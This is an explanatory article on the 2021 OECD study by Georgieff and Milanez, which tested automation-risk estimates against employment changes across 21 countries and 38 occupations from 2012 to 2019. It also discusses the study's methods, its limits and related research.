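# What Happened to Jobs at High Risk of Automation? The 2021 OECD Study by Georgieff and Milanez

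## Which predictions did the study test?

*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), a working paper by the economists Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez, compares estimates of how many jobs machines could take over with what then happened to employment. They wrote it for the Directorate for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The OECD published it on 25 January 2021 as No. 255 of its Social, Employment and Migration Working Papers. That month it also published a policy brief of the same title, a short summary for policymakers.

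Georgieff and Milanez tested whether the countries and occupations with the most jobs at risk of automation in 2012 had lost employment by 2019. The risk estimates came from a 2018 OECD paper, which relied on judgements that researchers in Oxford made in 2013. The study followed 38 occupations in 21 countries. Employment grew in every country, but by only 6% in the riskier half of the occupations, compared with 18% in the other half.

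### The Oxford estimate: 47% of American jobs

In *The Future of Employment*, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne (2013) estimated which American occupations computers and robots could take over. Economists had usually assumed that machines could replace people only in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. Frey and Osborne, both at the University of Oxford, thought that machine learning (software that finds patterns in data) and mobile robots could now do some non-routine tasks too, such as driving a car.

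They had no record of the new technologies' effects because firms had barely begun to use them, so they started with expert opinion. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read descriptions of 70 occupations in O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor, and labelled each one 1 for automatable or 0 for not automatable. An occupation received a 1 only if the group thought that state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data. The group labelled only the occupations it felt most confident about.

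A statistical model then extended these judgements to 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne chose nine O\*NET variables to stand for what they called engineering bottlenecks, the abilities that machines found hardest to match:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions;
- creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts;
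- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

The model computes a single number, *f*, from an occupation's nine scores and converts it into a probability of automation with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)). An *f* of zero gives a probability of one half, and larger values bring it closer to one. Frey and Osborne allowed the relation between the scores and *f* to be nonlinear, so originality, for example, could matter only in occupations that also require little dexterity.

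Frey and Osborne tested the model by fitting it to a random half of the 70 labelled occupations and applying it to the other half, and they repeated this 100 times. On average it scored 0.894 on a measure that equals 1 for perfect sorting and 0.5 for guesswork. This means that the model would rank a randomly chosen automatable occupation above a randomly chosen non-automatable one about 89 times in 100. This is a good result, but it shows only that the experts' labels were consistent with the nine variables, and the labels could still be wrong. Frey and Osborne acknowledged this by treating each label as a noisy measurement of whether the occupation was automatable, which nobody could observe until machines had taken it over.

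Finally, they sorted the occupations into three bands by probability of automation and counted the people employed in each in 2010. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 accounted for 47% of American employment, those between 0.3 and 0.7 for 19%, and those below 0.3 for 33%. The top band included most transport, logistics and office support workers, as well as factory workers, cashiers and telemarketers.

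The 47% figure became much better known than the conditions attached to it. Frey and Osborne had written that these occupations were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost. Cheap labour, regulation and public resistance could all slow automation, and the calculation left out any new work that the technology might create.

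### Tasks instead of occupations: 9%

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn argued that the Oxford estimate overstated the number of jobs at risk because it treated everyone in an occupation as alike. They reasoned that machines usually take over particular tasks, which can vary widely among people with the same job title. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% probability of automation, yet only 24% of these clerks did their work without either group work or face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople the probability was 92%, but only 4% worked without either.

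Arntz and colleagues used the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), an OECD survey in which workers report the tasks they do. The data placed American workers only in broad occupational groups, each covering many of the 702 Oxford occupations, so the researchers gave every American respondent all the Oxford probabilities that might apply. They estimated how these probabilities varied with respondents' tasks, education, pay and other characteristics, then gave more weight to whichever of a person's possible probabilities was closest to the estimate for that person. They repeated these two steps until the weights settled. The resulting equation gave a probability for each American respondent, and the researchers applied it to the survey answers from 20 other countries to calculate one for each respondent there.

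On average, 9% of jobs in the 21 countries had an automation probability above 70%. The share was lowest in Korea and Estonia (6%) and highest in Germany and Austria (12%). It was also 9% in the United States, although the calculation started from the same Oxford probabilities that had yielded 47%.

The share of jobs at high risk fell from 47% to 9% because the Oxford probabilities cluster near zero and one, which puts many jobs above any high threshold, while Arntz and colleagues' estimates for individual workers lie mostly in the middle. Much of this contrast must reflect real differences between workers, as the bookkeepers show. But some of it may come from the method, so the 9% is not simply a corrected version of the 47%. A regression's predictions generally vary less than the values that went into it, so fewer of them cross a fixed threshold of 70%. Using broad occupational groups adds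 to this smoothing.

### The estimates under test: 14%

Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, also estimated a separate probability for each job but stayed closer to the Oxford experts' original judgements. Georgieff and Milanez tested these estimates. Quintini (2019) described the three-step procedure in slides also called *Automation, Skills Use and Training*.

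1. Nedelkoska and Quintini looked for the occupations that the Oxford group had assessed among the Canadian respondents to the Survey of Adult Skills. They chose Canada because its data used a fine occupational classification. A broad group such as "drivers and mobile plant operators" puts taxi drivers together with crane operators; the Canadian codes keep them apart, so that an expert label reaches the workers it was meant for.
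2. They then related the labels to what those Canadian workers did all day. For this they picked out the survey's nearest equivalents to the Oxford bottlenecks, in dexterity, creativity and social skills. The fitted model describes how the probability of automation changes as a job contains more or less of each.
3. They applied the model to workers in the other countries, using each worker's own answers. A Norwegian and a Slovak in the same occupation can therefore receive different probabilities.

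The third step assumes that the same mix of tasks is equally easy to automate wherever people do it, an assumption Arntz and colleagues had stated for their own version. Quintini also warned that the method might overestimate at the low end.

Across 32 countries, 14% of jobs had a probability of automation above 70%. These are the jobs "at high risk" in the title of the 2021 study. Another 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%. The OECD's *Ensuring good jobs for all* describes these as likely to change significantly as machines take over some of their tasks. The Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018) gives a combined total of about 210 million jobs for the two groups. In the United States, 10% of jobs were at high risk, according to Hyee in *Technological change and the labour market*, so the finer classification still produced a share far below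 the Oxford figure.

The share of jobs at high risk varied far more between countries than it had in the calculations of Arntz and colleagues. It was 6.5% in Norway and 34.6% in the Slovak Republic. When Quintini broke down the gaps between Canada and the other countries, the mix of industries accounted for only about 30% of the variation, and differences in the tasks people did within the same industry accounted for the other 70%. A similar breakdown by occupation attributed the variation equally to the mix of occupations and to differences in tasks within them.

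### From a job's probability to an occupation's risk

Georgieff and Milanez could not follow the surveyed workers individually to 2019, so they took employment data from labour force surveys, the regular national household surveys that count how many people work in each occupation. They therefore needed a single risk figure for each occupation, and defined an occupation's automation risk as the share of its jobs that are high-risk.

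Three invented occupations of ten jobs each show how the calculation behaves:

| Occupation | Probability of automation of each job (%) | Average probability | Jobs above 70% | Automation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88, 81, 77, 74, 71, 69, 66, 62, 58, 44 | 69% | 5 | 50% |
| B | 78, 73, 64, 61, 57, 52, 48, 41, 35, 31 | 54% | 2 | 20% |
| C | 69 in all ten jobs | 69% | 0 | 0% |

Occupation A resembles food preparation assistants, who had the highest automation risk of the 38 occupations in the study, with 50.1% in high-risk jobs. At the other end, chief executives, senior officials and legislators had an automation risk of 1.1%. Occupation C is an extreme case that shows the effect of the threshold. Its jobs are on average as automatable as those in A, but its automation risk is zero because every job is just below the 70% threshold.

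Occupation B matters most for understanding the study. The average automation risk was 18%, counting each occupation equally whatever its size. (The growth figure for the less risky half is also 18%, by coincidence.) The nineteen occupations above this average make up the riskier half. They include assemblers, drivers, cleaners, building workers, several kinds of clerk, and electrical and electronic trades workers, who have the lowest risk of the nineteen. Only food preparation assistants had a risk above 50%, so most jobs in the other eighteen occupations were not at high risk.

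Georgieff and Milanez report in the study's abstract that employment grew by 6% "in jobs at high risk of automation", but this figure covers everyone employed in the nineteen occupations, including the majority whose own jobs fell below the high-risk threshold. Nobody measured what happened to the high-risk jobs themselves, and their number could have fallen or risen within an occupation whose total employment grew by 6%.

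### Technical feasibility without a date

A job's probability of automation measures how closely its tasks resemble those of occupations that a group of experts in 2013 thought machines could do in full. A probability of 75% does not mean that the job has a 75% chance of disappearing by a particular year. The measure covers only what is technically possible, not whether an employer would save money by buying the machine or whether the law would allow it. The research group Epoch AI reviewed such methods and found that they rate how automatable work is relative to other work but provide no concrete timeline, except for surveys that ask experts for dates.

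*Ensuring good jobs for all* refers to tasks that could be automated "over the next 10 to 20 years", similar to the decade or two that Frey and Osborne mentioned. It adds that there seems to be a large gap between what machines could do and what firms use them to do. Even the shorter period, ten years, is longer than the seven years from 2012 to 2019. The starting date is also slightly inexact. The OECD's brief gives 2012 as the year of the survey, but according to the OECD's list of survey years, workers in Greece, Lithuania and Slovenia, three of the 21 countries, answered in 2015.

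Estimates of automation risk rank countries and occupations, but they do not predict how many jobs will be lost by 2019 or any other year. A country where 14% of jobs were at high risk could have kept all of them without contradicting the estimates. If the ranking has any bearing on the near future, and nothing else offsets the effect, employment should have done worse where the risk was higher. Georgieff and Milanez could test this, first across countries and then across occupations.

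## Did countries with more jobs at risk lose employment?

Georgieff and Milanez compared automation risk in 21 countries (20 in Europe, plus the United States) in 2012 with employment growth up to 2019, the last year before the COVID-19 pandemic. They used labour force surveys to find the number of people working in each of 38 occupations in both years, which gives up to 798 combinations of country and occupation. The surveys were probably the European Union Labour Force Survey and the US Current Population Survey, which Georgieff and Hyee (2021) used for the same countries in *Artificial intelligence and employment*, a companion study of AI exposure (how far an occupation relies on abilities in which AI has advanced). The companion study counted the self-employed as well as employees.

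### Two averages of the same growth

Employment in each occupation in each country grew by an average of 12%, counting every occupation equally regardless of size. The OECD's brief also weights each occupation by its share of employment, which gives 8.4%, or about 1.2% a year. This weighted figure measures growth in the number of people with work.

In Finland the choice changes the sign. The unweighted average fell by about 2%, while total employment rose by 3.3%. An invented country with only two occupations shows how both can be true:

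| | Workers in 2012 | Workers in 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large occupation | 900 | 945 | +5% |
| Small occupation | 100 | 91 | −9% |
| Unweighted average of the two | | | −2% |
| All workers | 1,000 | 1,036 | +3.6% |

The claim that employment grew in every country is based on the weighted figures, which range from 3.3% in Finland to 23.5% in Ireland. It holds for the 21 countries in the study, but the OECD's brief extends it to "all OECD countries" in its key findings, and the organisation had 37 members at the time.

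Across the 21 countries, the unweighted average is higher than the weighted one, so small occupations must on the whole have grown faster than large ones. Without information and communications technology professionals, whose employment grew by 51.3%, the unweighted average would fall to about 11% for the other 37 occupations. Georgieff and Hyee, who left out the two technology occupations and added Hungary and Mexico, calculated 10.8% for the same years.

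Survey error may also push the unweighted figure up. Small occupations have few respondents, so their measured size fluctuates from year to year, and a percentage rise is larger than the percentage fall that reverses it. If one occupation appears to grow from 10,000 workers to 20,000 and another appears to shrink from 20,000 to 10,000, their combined total is unchanged, but the average of +100% and −50% is +25%.

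An unweighted average works well for comparing occupations, because each occupation is a separate test of the risk estimates. It works less well for comparing countries, because a country loses employment when fewer people work, whether or not its average occupation shrinks. The OECD's brief nevertheless uses unweighted growth throughout, for consistency with the working paper, so its comparison between countries measures growth in the average occupation. It gives the weighted figures only in a footnote.

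### "Not lower" or "higher"?

Countries with a higher automation risk in 2012 did not have lower employment growth over the next seven years, according to the OECD's brief. Growth was below the 21-country average in Norway, which had the lowest risk, and slightly above it in the Slovak Republic, which had the highest. Growth varied among high-risk countries, though, and was below average in Slovenia.

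The OECD makes a stronger claim on its web page for the same brief, that the riskier countries had *higher* growth. Ellen Marrison, who summarised the working paper for the American non-profit SSTI, also reported this as its finding. Hyee writes in consecutive sentences that growth was not lower and that "occupational employment growth" was higher. Her wording suggests that the stronger claim refers to the unweighted average over occupations.

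Saying that employment growth was "higher" in riskier countries requires stronger evidence than saying it was "not lower". Imagine a line drawn through 21 points, one for each country, with growth plotted against risk. Growth is "higher" if the line slopes upwards, and "not lower" if there is no good evidence that it slopes downwards, so the line could be flat or slope upwards by no more than chance would produce. Suppose that growth rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points of risk, with a margin of error of 3 points either way. It would be correct to say that the riskier countries among these 21 grew faster. But the true relationship between risk and growth could be anything from −1 to +5, so a test of whether the two are related at all would show only that growth was not lower.

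In that example, a modest loss would also remain possible. A slope of −1 would mean about 3 points less growth in the Slovak Republic than in Norway, whose risk was 28 points lower. The OECD's brief gives neither the actual slope nor its margin of error, so it is unclear how large a loss the real data rule out. The safer reading is that employment growth was "not lower" in countries with more jobs at risk, which still counts against the simplest fear about automation, that the countries with the most automatable work would fall visibly behind.

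### Recovery, wealth and regulation

In 2012, many countries were still recovering from the 2008 financial crisis. Countries that had lost the most employment in the crisis gained the most between 2012 and 2019. If these countries had also had the highest automation risk, their recovery might have hidden jobs lost to automation. Georgieff and Milanez found that the countries the crisis hit hardest were not the ones at highest risk.

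They also allowed for differences in wealth, taxes, product market regulation, and labour market institutions and policies, and the result did not change. Each could affect employment. Taxes on labour make hiring more expensive, for instance, and employment protection can delay layoffs. Product market rules affect how easily new firms can compete, and so whether a firm that saves money through automation has to pass the saving on to customers.

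Some of these conditions do seem to matter for how technology affects jobs. Albanesi, Dias da Silva, Jimeno and colleagues (2024) studied AI and software in 16 European countries from 2011 to 2019. On average, occupations more exposed to AI increased their share of employment, but the strength of this link varied by country. The variation appeared to be related to education, how quickly technology spread, and how strict product market regulation and employment protection were.

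These checks are limited, however, because the study covers only 21 countries. National wealth or tax policy can take at most 21 different values, no matter how many occupations the data contain. Each added control also leaves less information for estimating the effect of risk, which widens the margin of error and makes a real negative effect harder to detect. The result held after these checks, which is reassuring about the specific alternatives that Georgieff and Milanez tested but does not make the absence of an effect much more certain.

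### How automation could leave total employment intact

Georgieff and Milanez suggest that automation destroyed some jobs and helped to create others. When machines take over people's tasks, economists call the resulting loss of work the displacement effect. The productivity effect works in the opposite direction. Automation lowers production costs, so prices fall, people buy more, and firms need more workers for the remaining tasks.

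Suppose 100 workers at a factory make 1,000 chairs a week, and new machines take over some of the tasks so that 80 workers can make the same number. If sales stay at 1,000, the displacement effect eliminates 20 jobs. But chairs are now cheaper to make, and if the factory cuts its price, sales may rise. The factory needs 88 workers to make 1,100 chairs, 100 to make 1,250, and 112 to make 1,400. Each chair takes a fifth less labour in all three cases, so the effect on jobs depends on how much of the saving the factory passes on through lower prices and how strongly buyers respond.

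Demand sometimes responds very strongly to lower prices. Georgieff and Hyee cite the weaving of cloth in the nineteenth century, when machines took over 98% of the tasks. Cloth became cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that the number of weavers rose. If the labour needed for a yard of cloth also fell by 98%, output must have grown more than fiftyfold. As they point out, this effect can save an occupation only if machines leave some of its tasks to people, since higher sales don't require more workers once machines do everything.

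The new jobs can be in a different factory or even a different industry. People who spend less on chairs may eat out more often, so restaurants hire more workers. Hyee adds a third possibility, the reinstatement effect, in which technology creates new tasks. Either would allow a country's total employment to grow while particular occupations declined, so country-level results cannot show what happened to assemblers or clerks.

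Trade also complicates the comparison. A country that automates may win orders from abroad, and some of the jobs it gains may come at the expense of its competitors. Its employment could therefore grow even if automation had created no additional jobs across all countries combined.

### Productivity and robots

If the productivity effect explains the result, productivity should have grown faster where automation risk was higher. A chart in the OECD's brief shows that it did, measuring labour productivity as gross domestic product per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. The chart labels only 19 of the 21 countries, leaving out Ireland and Greece, and with so few points, one or two countries can noticeably change the slope of the line.

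A second chart compares employment growth with the percentage change in each country's stock of industrial robots between 2012 and 2019. Unlike risk, which concerns only what machines could do, this stock measures machines that firms installed. The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, which adds up yearly installations and assumes that every robot works for exactly 12 years. As with risk, there are two claims. According to the chart's title, countries that invested more in robots had greater employment growth, but the claim in the accompanying text is only that their growth was not lower.

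Percentage growth is a doubtful measure of investment in robots, because it is largest in countries that started with hardly any. If a country of a million workers goes from 50 robots to 200, its stock grows by 300%, but it has added only 0.15 robots per thousand workers. A country that goes from 20 robots per thousand workers to 25 has added over thirty times as many per worker, yet its stock has grown by only 25%. The chart omits Lithuania and Estonia for readability, but the OECD reports that including them gives qualitatively the same result.

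The OECD calls both charts suggestive, and there is another explanation for each. Poorer countries often have faster productivity growth because they can adopt equipment and methods that richer countries already use. They may also have a higher automation risk because they have not yet adopted them. Comparing Finland with Lithuania, Georgieff and Hyee suggest that by 2012 technology may already have taken over some of the physical work in Finland that Lithuanians still did by hand. A country in Lithuania's position would then start with more automatable jobs and have faster productivity growth, even if that growth came from better roads, better management or foreign investment. Georgieff and Milanez adjusted for wealth when they compared risk with employment, but not in the productivity chart.

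Cause and effect could also run the other way in the robot chart. A manufacturer with many orders hires people and buys robots at the same time, and it has more reason to buy robots where workers are scarce. Employment and the number of robots would then both rise because business was good.

Neither chart shows the middle steps of the proposed mechanism. To confirm it, researchers would need to show that firms in countries with more jobs at risk automated more, that automation lowered their prices, and that lower prices raised sales enough to restore the lost work. Averages for about twenty countries cannot separate those steps from the other differences between countries such as Norway and the Slovak Republic.

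Studies of regions and industries, which allow more comparisons than studies of countries, give some support to both halves of the explanation. In later work on regional labour markets, the OECD reports that automation was linked to regional productivity growth, and that it displaced workers in a small but significant number of regions. Mammadov (2026), in *Automation and Jobs*, examined 18 industries in 32 European countries from 1994 to 2019 and found that employment in routine-intensive activities tended to fall where there were more robots. National employment can keep growing despite such losses if other regions and industries hire enough people.

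## Did employment shrink in the high-risk occupations, and what happened to their workers?

Employment grew overall in the riskier half of the occupations, but much more slowly than in the other half. On average across the 21 countries, counting every occupation equally, it rose by 6% in the nineteen occupations with the highest automation risk and by 18% in the other nineteen. Over seven years, that is about 0.8% a year compared with 2.4%.

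An occupation can gain jobs and still lose ground. Suppose that an invented country has 1,000 workers, split equally between the two halves in 2012, and that each half grows at the study's average rate:

| | Workers in 2012 | Workers in 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier half | 500 | 530 | +30 |
| Less risky half | 500 | 590 | +90 |
| All workers | 1,000 | 1,120 | +120 |
| Riskier half's share of employment | 50% | 47.3% | −2.7 points |

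The riskier half has 30 more jobs than before, but only a quarter of the new jobs are there.

The gap remains when outliers are excluded from both halves. Without information and communications technology professionals, the fastest-growing occupation at 51.3%, the less risky half would average about 16%. In their companion study, Georgieff and Hyee found growth of 40.9% among food preparation assistants, the outlier in the riskier half. Without an occupation growing that fast, the riskier half would average about 4%, leaving a gap of about 12 points.

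The OECD's chart of growth by occupation shows the same pattern. Fifteen of the nineteen occupations in the riskier half grew more slowly than the overall average of 12%, but so did nine of the nineteen in the other half, including teachers and chief executives. Automation risk is therefore a weak predictor of growth in any single occupation.

### Which occupations shrank?

Only a few occupations lost employment. The largest fall, 13.5%, was among "other clerical support workers", a residual category that includes filing clerks, mail carriers and library clerks. In its brief, the OECD lists five more declining occupations and describes all six as having been at high risk in 2012. Two entries on that list do not fit the brief's own charts, which rank the 38 occupations by risk and by growth:

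| Occupation | On the OECD's list of declines? | Rank by automation risk (1 = highest) | Rank by growth (38 = lowest) | Change according to Georgieff and Hyee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other clerical support workers | Yes | 15 | 38 | −9.2% |
| Handicraft and printing workers | Yes | 12 | 37 | −7.9% |
| Skilled agricultural workers | Yes | 13 | 36 | −8.2% |
| Metal and machinery workers | Yes | 11 | 35 | −1.7% |
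| Agricultural, forestry and fishery labourers | No | 8 | 34 | No decline |
| Sales workers | Yes | 20 | 33 | No decline |
| Skilled forestry, fishery and hunting workers | Yes | 2 | 25 | No decline |

Sales workers rank twentieth by risk, just below the average, which puts them in the less risky half. Skilled forestry, fishery and hunting workers were at high risk, but their employment does not seem to have declined. In the chart, it grew faster than that of cleaners and drivers, neither of which the OECD lists as shrinking. The fifth-lowest place belongs to agricultural, forestry and fishery labourers, a group with a similar name. A mix-up between the two is the most likely explanation, though Hyee later repeated the forestry entry and left out sales workers.

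Employment fell in four occupations in every version of the evidence: other clerical support workers, handicraft and printing workers, skilled agricultural workers, and metal and machinery workers. All four are in the riskier half. For sales workers and farm labourers, employment probably changed so little that whether it rose or fell depends on which countries are included.

The choice of countries affects even the largest decline. When Georgieff and Hyee included Hungary and Mexico, the average fall in employment among other clerical support workers shrank from 13.5% to 9.2%. If nothing else in the data changed, employment in this occupation must have grown by an average of about 36% in those two countries. The exact percentages for single occupations are therefore less reliable than the difference between the two halves.

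All these figures count workers regardless of their hours. Georgieff and Hyee found that usual weekly hours fell by 0.4% in the average occupation but by 2.0% among sales workers. Even if the number of sales workers had stayed the same, their total hours would have fallen by about 2%.

### The riskiest occupations kept growing

Employment clearly fell in four occupations, none of which was among the ten at highest risk of automation. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk and the second-fastest employment growth, after technology professionals. Assemblers ranked third by risk and eighth by growth. Two groups of office workers had similar automation risk, but employment of general and keyboard clerks grew faster than average, while other clerical support workers had the largest fall of any occupation.

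On average, employment grew more slowly in occupations with higher risk estimates, but the estimates did not identify which occupations would decline. The number of kitchen assistants may have grown because a machine that could do their work costs more than their usually low wages, and because people ate out more as the economy recovered. Survey error could also have exaggerated the growth. The recovery in manufacturing after the financial crisis could plausibly explain the growth in assemblers. These explanations are all compatible with the risk estimates, which concern only whether automation is technically feasible.

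### Time with the same employer

Georgieff and Milanez also measured job stability by tenure, the time a worker has spent with their current employer. They adjusted it for age because an ageing workforce raises average tenure even if jobs become no more secure. According to the OECD's *Stay not leave*, a chapter on employee retention, workers aged 55 to 64 had been with their employer for an average of 18 years and 10 months in 2019, compared with 10 years and 1 month for those aged 30 to 54. If five in every hundred workers moved from the younger group to the older one, average tenure would rise by about five months even if tenure at each age stayed the same.

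Age-adjusted tenure fell more in riskier occupations. For every additional 10 percentage points of automation risk, the fall was 0.80 percentage points larger, which the OECD equates to about one month over the seven years. Average tenure is around ten years, or 120 months, so 0.8% of it is about one month. If the relationship held across the whole range of risk, tenure would have fallen by nearly five months more for food preparation assistants than for chief executives.

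That effect is modest compared with the general trend. *Stay not leave* calculates that tenure fell by an average of 8.8 months in 30 OECD countries over roughly the same period, after adjusting for changes in the workforce. Falling tenure is also not always bad for workers, because people leave employers for better jobs as well as through layoffs. The same chapter reports that moves from job to job became more common, while the risk of being laid off fell on average.

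New recruits start with no tenure, so an occupation that hires many of them will have a lower average even if nobody leaves. If ten newcomers join 100 workers with an average tenure of ten years, the average drops to 9.1 years. Employment grew more slowly in the riskier half of occupations, so hiring should generally have lowered average tenure less there. Tenure nevertheless fell more in these occupations, which suggests that people were leaving their employers sooner, although tenure figures alone cannot show whether they chose to.

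The link between risk and falling tenure was particularly strong for older workers. In its work on ageing and employment, the OECD found that workers over 55 were 14% more likely than younger ones to work in routine manual occupations, and that older workers who lose their jobs face a high risk of long-term unemployment. Those who find work again also tend to take a larger pay cut than younger people do.

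### Why the employment rate of low-educated workers held up

Low-educated workers, those without upper secondary education, were the most exposed to slow growth in the riskier half of occupations. In 2012, 74% of them worked in these occupations, compared with 53% of workers with a middle level of education and 13% of highly educated workers. Yet between 2012 and 2019, the employment rate of low-educated people (the share who had work) did no worse than the rates of the other groups.

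The OECD's explanation is that the number of low-educated people fell along with the demand for their work. Their share of the working-age population dropped by an average of 4 percentage points in the countries studied. Marrison attributes this to a general rise in the workforce's skills. Much of such a change normally happens because older people with little schooling retire and younger people stay in education longer.

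At the same time, the low-educated workers who remained became more concentrated in the riskiest occupations. The average share working in the six riskiest rose by 5.9%. These are food preparation assistants, assemblers, factory machine operators, drivers, labourers in industry and transport, and skilled workers in forestry, fishing and hunting.

An invented country with 1,000 people of working age in both years shows how a stable employment rate can go together with fewer jobs and greater concentration:

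| Low-educated people | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Of working age | 250 | 210 |
| Employed | 150 | 126 |
| Employment rate | 60% | 60% |
| Employed in the six riskiest occupations | 60 | 53 |
| Share of low-educated workers in those six | 40% | 42% |

The table treats the 5.9% as a relative increase, from 40% to about 42%. If the OECD meant percentage points, the share would rise to almost 46%. In the example, low-educated people have 24 fewer jobs in 2019, including seven fewer in the riskiest occupations. But their jobs in other occupations fell at a faster rate, so a larger share of those still working are in the riskiest occupations.

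### Individual workers

Automation can harm some workers even when a group's employment rate is stable. If a factory lays off a 58-year-old packer who then stops looking for work, and a restaurant hires a low-educated 20-year-old who had been unemployed, the group's employment rate stays the same. Because Georgieff and Milanez compared groups, their results cannot show how many workers moved to better jobs and how many accepted lower pay or retired early.

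Researchers in Sweden and the Netherlands have used official records to follow individual workers. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, compared Swedes whose occupations later declined with similar workers whose occupations did not. Between 1986 and 2013, occupational decline reduced average cumulative earnings by no more than 2% to 5%. Affected workers earned less while employed, worked for fewer years, and spent more time in unemployment and retraining.

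In a 2019 version of the study, Edin and colleagues reported that people who had started near the bottom of their occupation's pay range lost considerably more than average. The Swedish results cover declines from any cause, including trade and changes in taste, so they indicate how a shrinking occupation affects its workers but don't isolate the effect of automation.

In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) used Dutch records of firms' spending on automation. Firms often make these investments in bursts, so the researchers could compare workers before and after a sudden rise in spending. They found that existing employees became more likely to leave the firm.

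*Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the same research, put the loss of wage income over five years at about 8% of one year's earnings. Someone earning €30,000 a year would lose about €2,400 in total. Hourly pay barely changed, so the loss came mainly from days without work, and benefits made up for only part of it. Older workers and those who had been with the firm longest bore a disproportionate share. This fits Georgieff and Milanez's finding that the link between risk and falling tenure was stronger among older workers. But the losses built up gradually, and automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs do.

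Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) used Dutch data from 2009 to 2020 and found that robots lowered the earnings and employment of workers whose tasks the robots could take over, such as blue-collar workers in routine jobs, while other workers benefited. About half of the apparent effects arose because firms that adopted robots also hired people with higher earning potential. A comparison of groups cannot separate such changes in who is hired from effects on individual workers.

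### Policy advice and the COVID-19 warning

Georgieff and Milanez concluded that "anxiety around a jobless future may be overblown", as Marrison quotes them, but that governments should help those who may not share in the gains. They recommended training to help people, especially low-skilled workers, move between jobs, and social protection to support them in the meantime. Young people also needed attention because fewer of them could expect to start their careers in low-skilled work. In its brief, the OECD therefore advises governments to forecast which skills employers will need as automation spreads and to match education to those skills.

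Retraining is a large task. In an OECD case study on planning for the future of work, Broecke (2021) noted that six in ten adults lacked basic computer skills or had no experience with computers. He argued that income support should give people time to find a job that suits their skills, and that governments should expect recipients to join training or similar measures in return. He also noted that workers tend to leave declining occupations more smoothly where unions and employers' organisations represent their members well and negotiate constructively.

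The study appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic, which Georgieff and Milanez warned could speed up automation. Firms wanted to depend less on human labour and reduce contact between employees. Some might also bring production back from abroad, and higher wages at home would give them a reason to automate.

The study's data end in 2019, so this was a concern about the future rather than a finding. In a survey of more than 40,000 employers in 40 countries, cited by the OECD, the share who had trouble finding the workers they needed rose from about 55% in 2019 to 75% in 2022. Such shortages make layoffs less likely, but they also give employers another reason to automate.

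## How well does the study test the predictions, and what have later tests found?

The OECD concludes in its brief that its risk estimates "were good predictors of subsequent employment growth". The employment figures support this, at least roughly, if it means that the estimates ranked occupations in a useful order. They provide little evidence that the estimates predicted how many jobs would be lost. They also don't show that automation held back employment in the riskier occupations, because several other causes could explain the figures.

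### Order, number and cause

The OECD's charts rank 38 occupations by automation risk and by job growth. The correlation calculated from these rankings is −0.38. It would be −1 if growth fell steadily from the safest occupation to the riskiest, and 0 if the two rankings were unrelated. Chance alone would produce a correlation this strong only about one time in fifty. Within the riskier half, however, the correlation is +0.36, so the riskiest occupations tended, if anything, to grow faster, although nineteen occupations are too few to rule out chance. Calling the risk estimates "good predictors" is therefore generous, because they would have helped someone choose between the safer and riskier halves but not among the occupations in the riskier half.

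The study cannot confirm or refute a predicted number of job losses because the estimates give no date for them. If machines were eliminating all the high-risk jobs, 14% of the total, at an even pace over twenty years, about 5% of jobs would have disappeared by 2019. Hiring elsewhere could easily have offset that loss in countries where employment grew by 8.4%, so the growth rules out only a large net loss by 2019.

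The size of the high-risk group also depends on how probable automation must be for a job to count as high-risk. In *Behind the headline number*, the Australian economists Coelli and Borland (2019) recalculated Frey and Osborne's American figure with other thresholds. It rose to 64% of employees with a threshold of 0.5 and fell to 31% with a threshold of 0.9.

As for cause, the two halves differ in much more than how easily machines could do the work. Education is the clearest example, because most low-educated workers but few highly educated ones were in the riskier half. Suppose that an invented country has 1,000 workers in both years, and that each education group keeps its 2012 share in the riskier half (74%, 53% and 13%, from low to high):

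| | 2012 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-educated workers | 200 | 160 | −20% |
| Middle-educated workers | 450 | 450 | 0% |
| Highly educated workers | 350 | 390 | +11% |
| Jobs in the riskier half | 432 | 408 | −6% |
| Jobs in the other half | 568 | 592 | +4% |

Growth in the two halves differs by about 10 percentage points, close to the study's 12, even though no machine has replaced anyone in this country. The drop in the low-educated share, from 20% to 16%, matches the OECD average for the working-age population. The other starting numbers are invented.

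Georgieff and Milanez have a reply. If low-educated workers had simply become scarcer, employers would have competed for those who remained, and their employment rate should have risen relative to other groups. It only kept pace, which suggests that demand for their work fell too. (Higher pay could have absorbed some of the scarcity instead.)

But demand can fall for reasons other than automation. Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2022) reports that the number of American telemarketers fell by 51% between 2008 and 2018. The Bureau's researchers attribute this mostly to caller ID and do-not-call registries. They attribute a 41% fall in the number of computer programmers mainly to offshoring.

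### Seven years and 38 groups

Seven years is a short time to look for the effects of a technology. Handel's list of the American occupations that lost the most jobs between 1999 and 2018 has data entry keyers, typists and sewing machine operators near the top. Most of these losses were continuing effects of older machines, including the personal computers that spread in the 1980s.

Newer technology may not have had time to show its effects by 2019, so the gap between the halves in the OECD's estimates could still widen. Some of the gap may also be a late effect of earlier computerisation. Georgieff and Milanez could answer that firms usually automate the easiest work first, so if the ranking is useful, some effect should appear early. That defends the ranking but does not show which technology was responsible.

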